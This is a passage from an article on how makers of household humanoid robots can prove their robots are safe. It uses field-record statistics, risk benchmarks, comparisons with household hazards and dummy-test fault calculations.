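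Koetsier (2026), in *Humanoid Robots Are Leaving Safety Cages. Proving Actual Safety Is Harder*, reports the view of Erikk Cass, of the data company iMerit, that people should trust makers who can show that their robots learn from every failure. This is good advice, although iMerit has a commercial interest in it. However, the robots that learn fastest have the shortest record in their current form, which makes it harder to prove that they are safe.

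A robot's safety record under supervision understates how dangerous it would be on its own. If operators and staff prevent nine out of ten injuries, 1,000 robot-years without an injury rule out only injury rates above 3 per 100 robot-years for the same robot unsupervised. A maker that withdraws its operators to save money can't keep relying on the supervised record.

Early customers aren't typical either. Suppose only 50 of 1,000 homes have a toddler. For those homes, the clean record rules out only rates above 6 in 100, however well the robots did in the other 950. Light use also weakens the evidence, because a robot that works three hours a week gets a seventh as much experience as one that works three hours a day.

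The maker also has to hear about the injuries. If only half are reported, the upper limit doubles. Injuries also may not be independent, since one bad update could hurt people in many homes on the same day, after years without any injuries.

### How safe is safe enough?

Even one serious injury a year per 100,000 robots would mean 100 serious injuries a year if 10 million robots were in use. Britain's Health and Safety Executive has long used two rough benchmarks for a person's yearly risk of death from a hazard: 1 in a million is broadly acceptable, and 1 in 10,000 is the most that members of the public should have to tolerate. Between the two, whoever creates the risk should keep reducing it until further reductions would cost grossly more than they are worth.

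Comparisons with other household risks suggest a strict target. Falling furniture and televisions kill about 15 American children a year, or one per 9 million of the country's roughly 130 million households. The US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention counted 468 deaths from dog attacks between 2011 and 2021, about 43 a year. That is one death a year per 1.4 million of the around 60 million households with dogs, although some victims didn't live with the dog. To show that a robot kills less often than dogs do, a maker would need over 4 million robot-years without a death.

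Comparing robots to dogs is also generous to the robots. Many owners love their dog and know its temper, and a software update can change how many robots behave overnight, which can't happen with dogs. What people expect of a robot is closer to what they expect of furniture. Few parents would accept a robot that occasionally fell over, even if it folded the laundry.

A human helper can also drop a pan or trip over a child. There are no good figures for how often this happens, and the fair comparison depends on what the robot replaces. A disabled person who can't get a drink alone may face real danger without help, or may depend on a carer who sometimes makes mistakes. A robot that injures its user occasionally could still make that person safer and more independent. For a family with a toddler, the robot mostly replaces a parent folding towels, which is about as safe as housework gets. (A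 parent with less housework might watch the toddler more, but might also look at a phone.)

A single limit for all homes would therefore be too strict for some disabled users and too lax for toddlers.

### Adding tests to field hours

A maker can't wait for 300,000 robot-years of operation before selling its first robot. It can learn more about the risk by measuring how likely each step leading to an injury is, because falls are much more common than injuries and tests can use a dummy in place of a child.

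Suppose 1,000 robots spend a year in homes with small children and fall 100 times, never with a child in reach. Allowing for chance, the true rate is below about 0.12 falls a year, and a child is within reach in at most 3 per cent of falls. Suppose also that tests with child dummies put the chance of serious injury in such a fall at no more than 5 per cent. The upper limit is then

0.12 × 0.03 × 0.05 ≈ 0.00018

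or 18 in 100,000 robot-years. Counting only injuries, the same year of use would rule out nothing below 300 in 100,000. (The combined confidence may be somewhat lower than 95 per cent, since any of the three limits could be wrong.)

The result is still 18 times the target of 1 in 100,000, but the maker now knows what to work on. The robot would meet the target if its falls were a sixth as frequent and a third as harmful. The maker could measure the effect of lighter limbs in a week of dummy tests, and use the study group's stability tests to check whether an update has made falls more likely before any family receives it.

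The calculation covers only falls, so the maker needs a similar one for every other hazard on its list, such as burns, trapped fingers and dropped objects, and has to add up the results. Dummy tests are also limited by the data behind them, which are sparse for small children. No test covers an accident that nobody thought of, so the maker's only evidence about those is its field record. Even 1,000 robot-years without a serious injury are still consistent with a rate of up to 3 serious injuries a year in every 1,000 homes.
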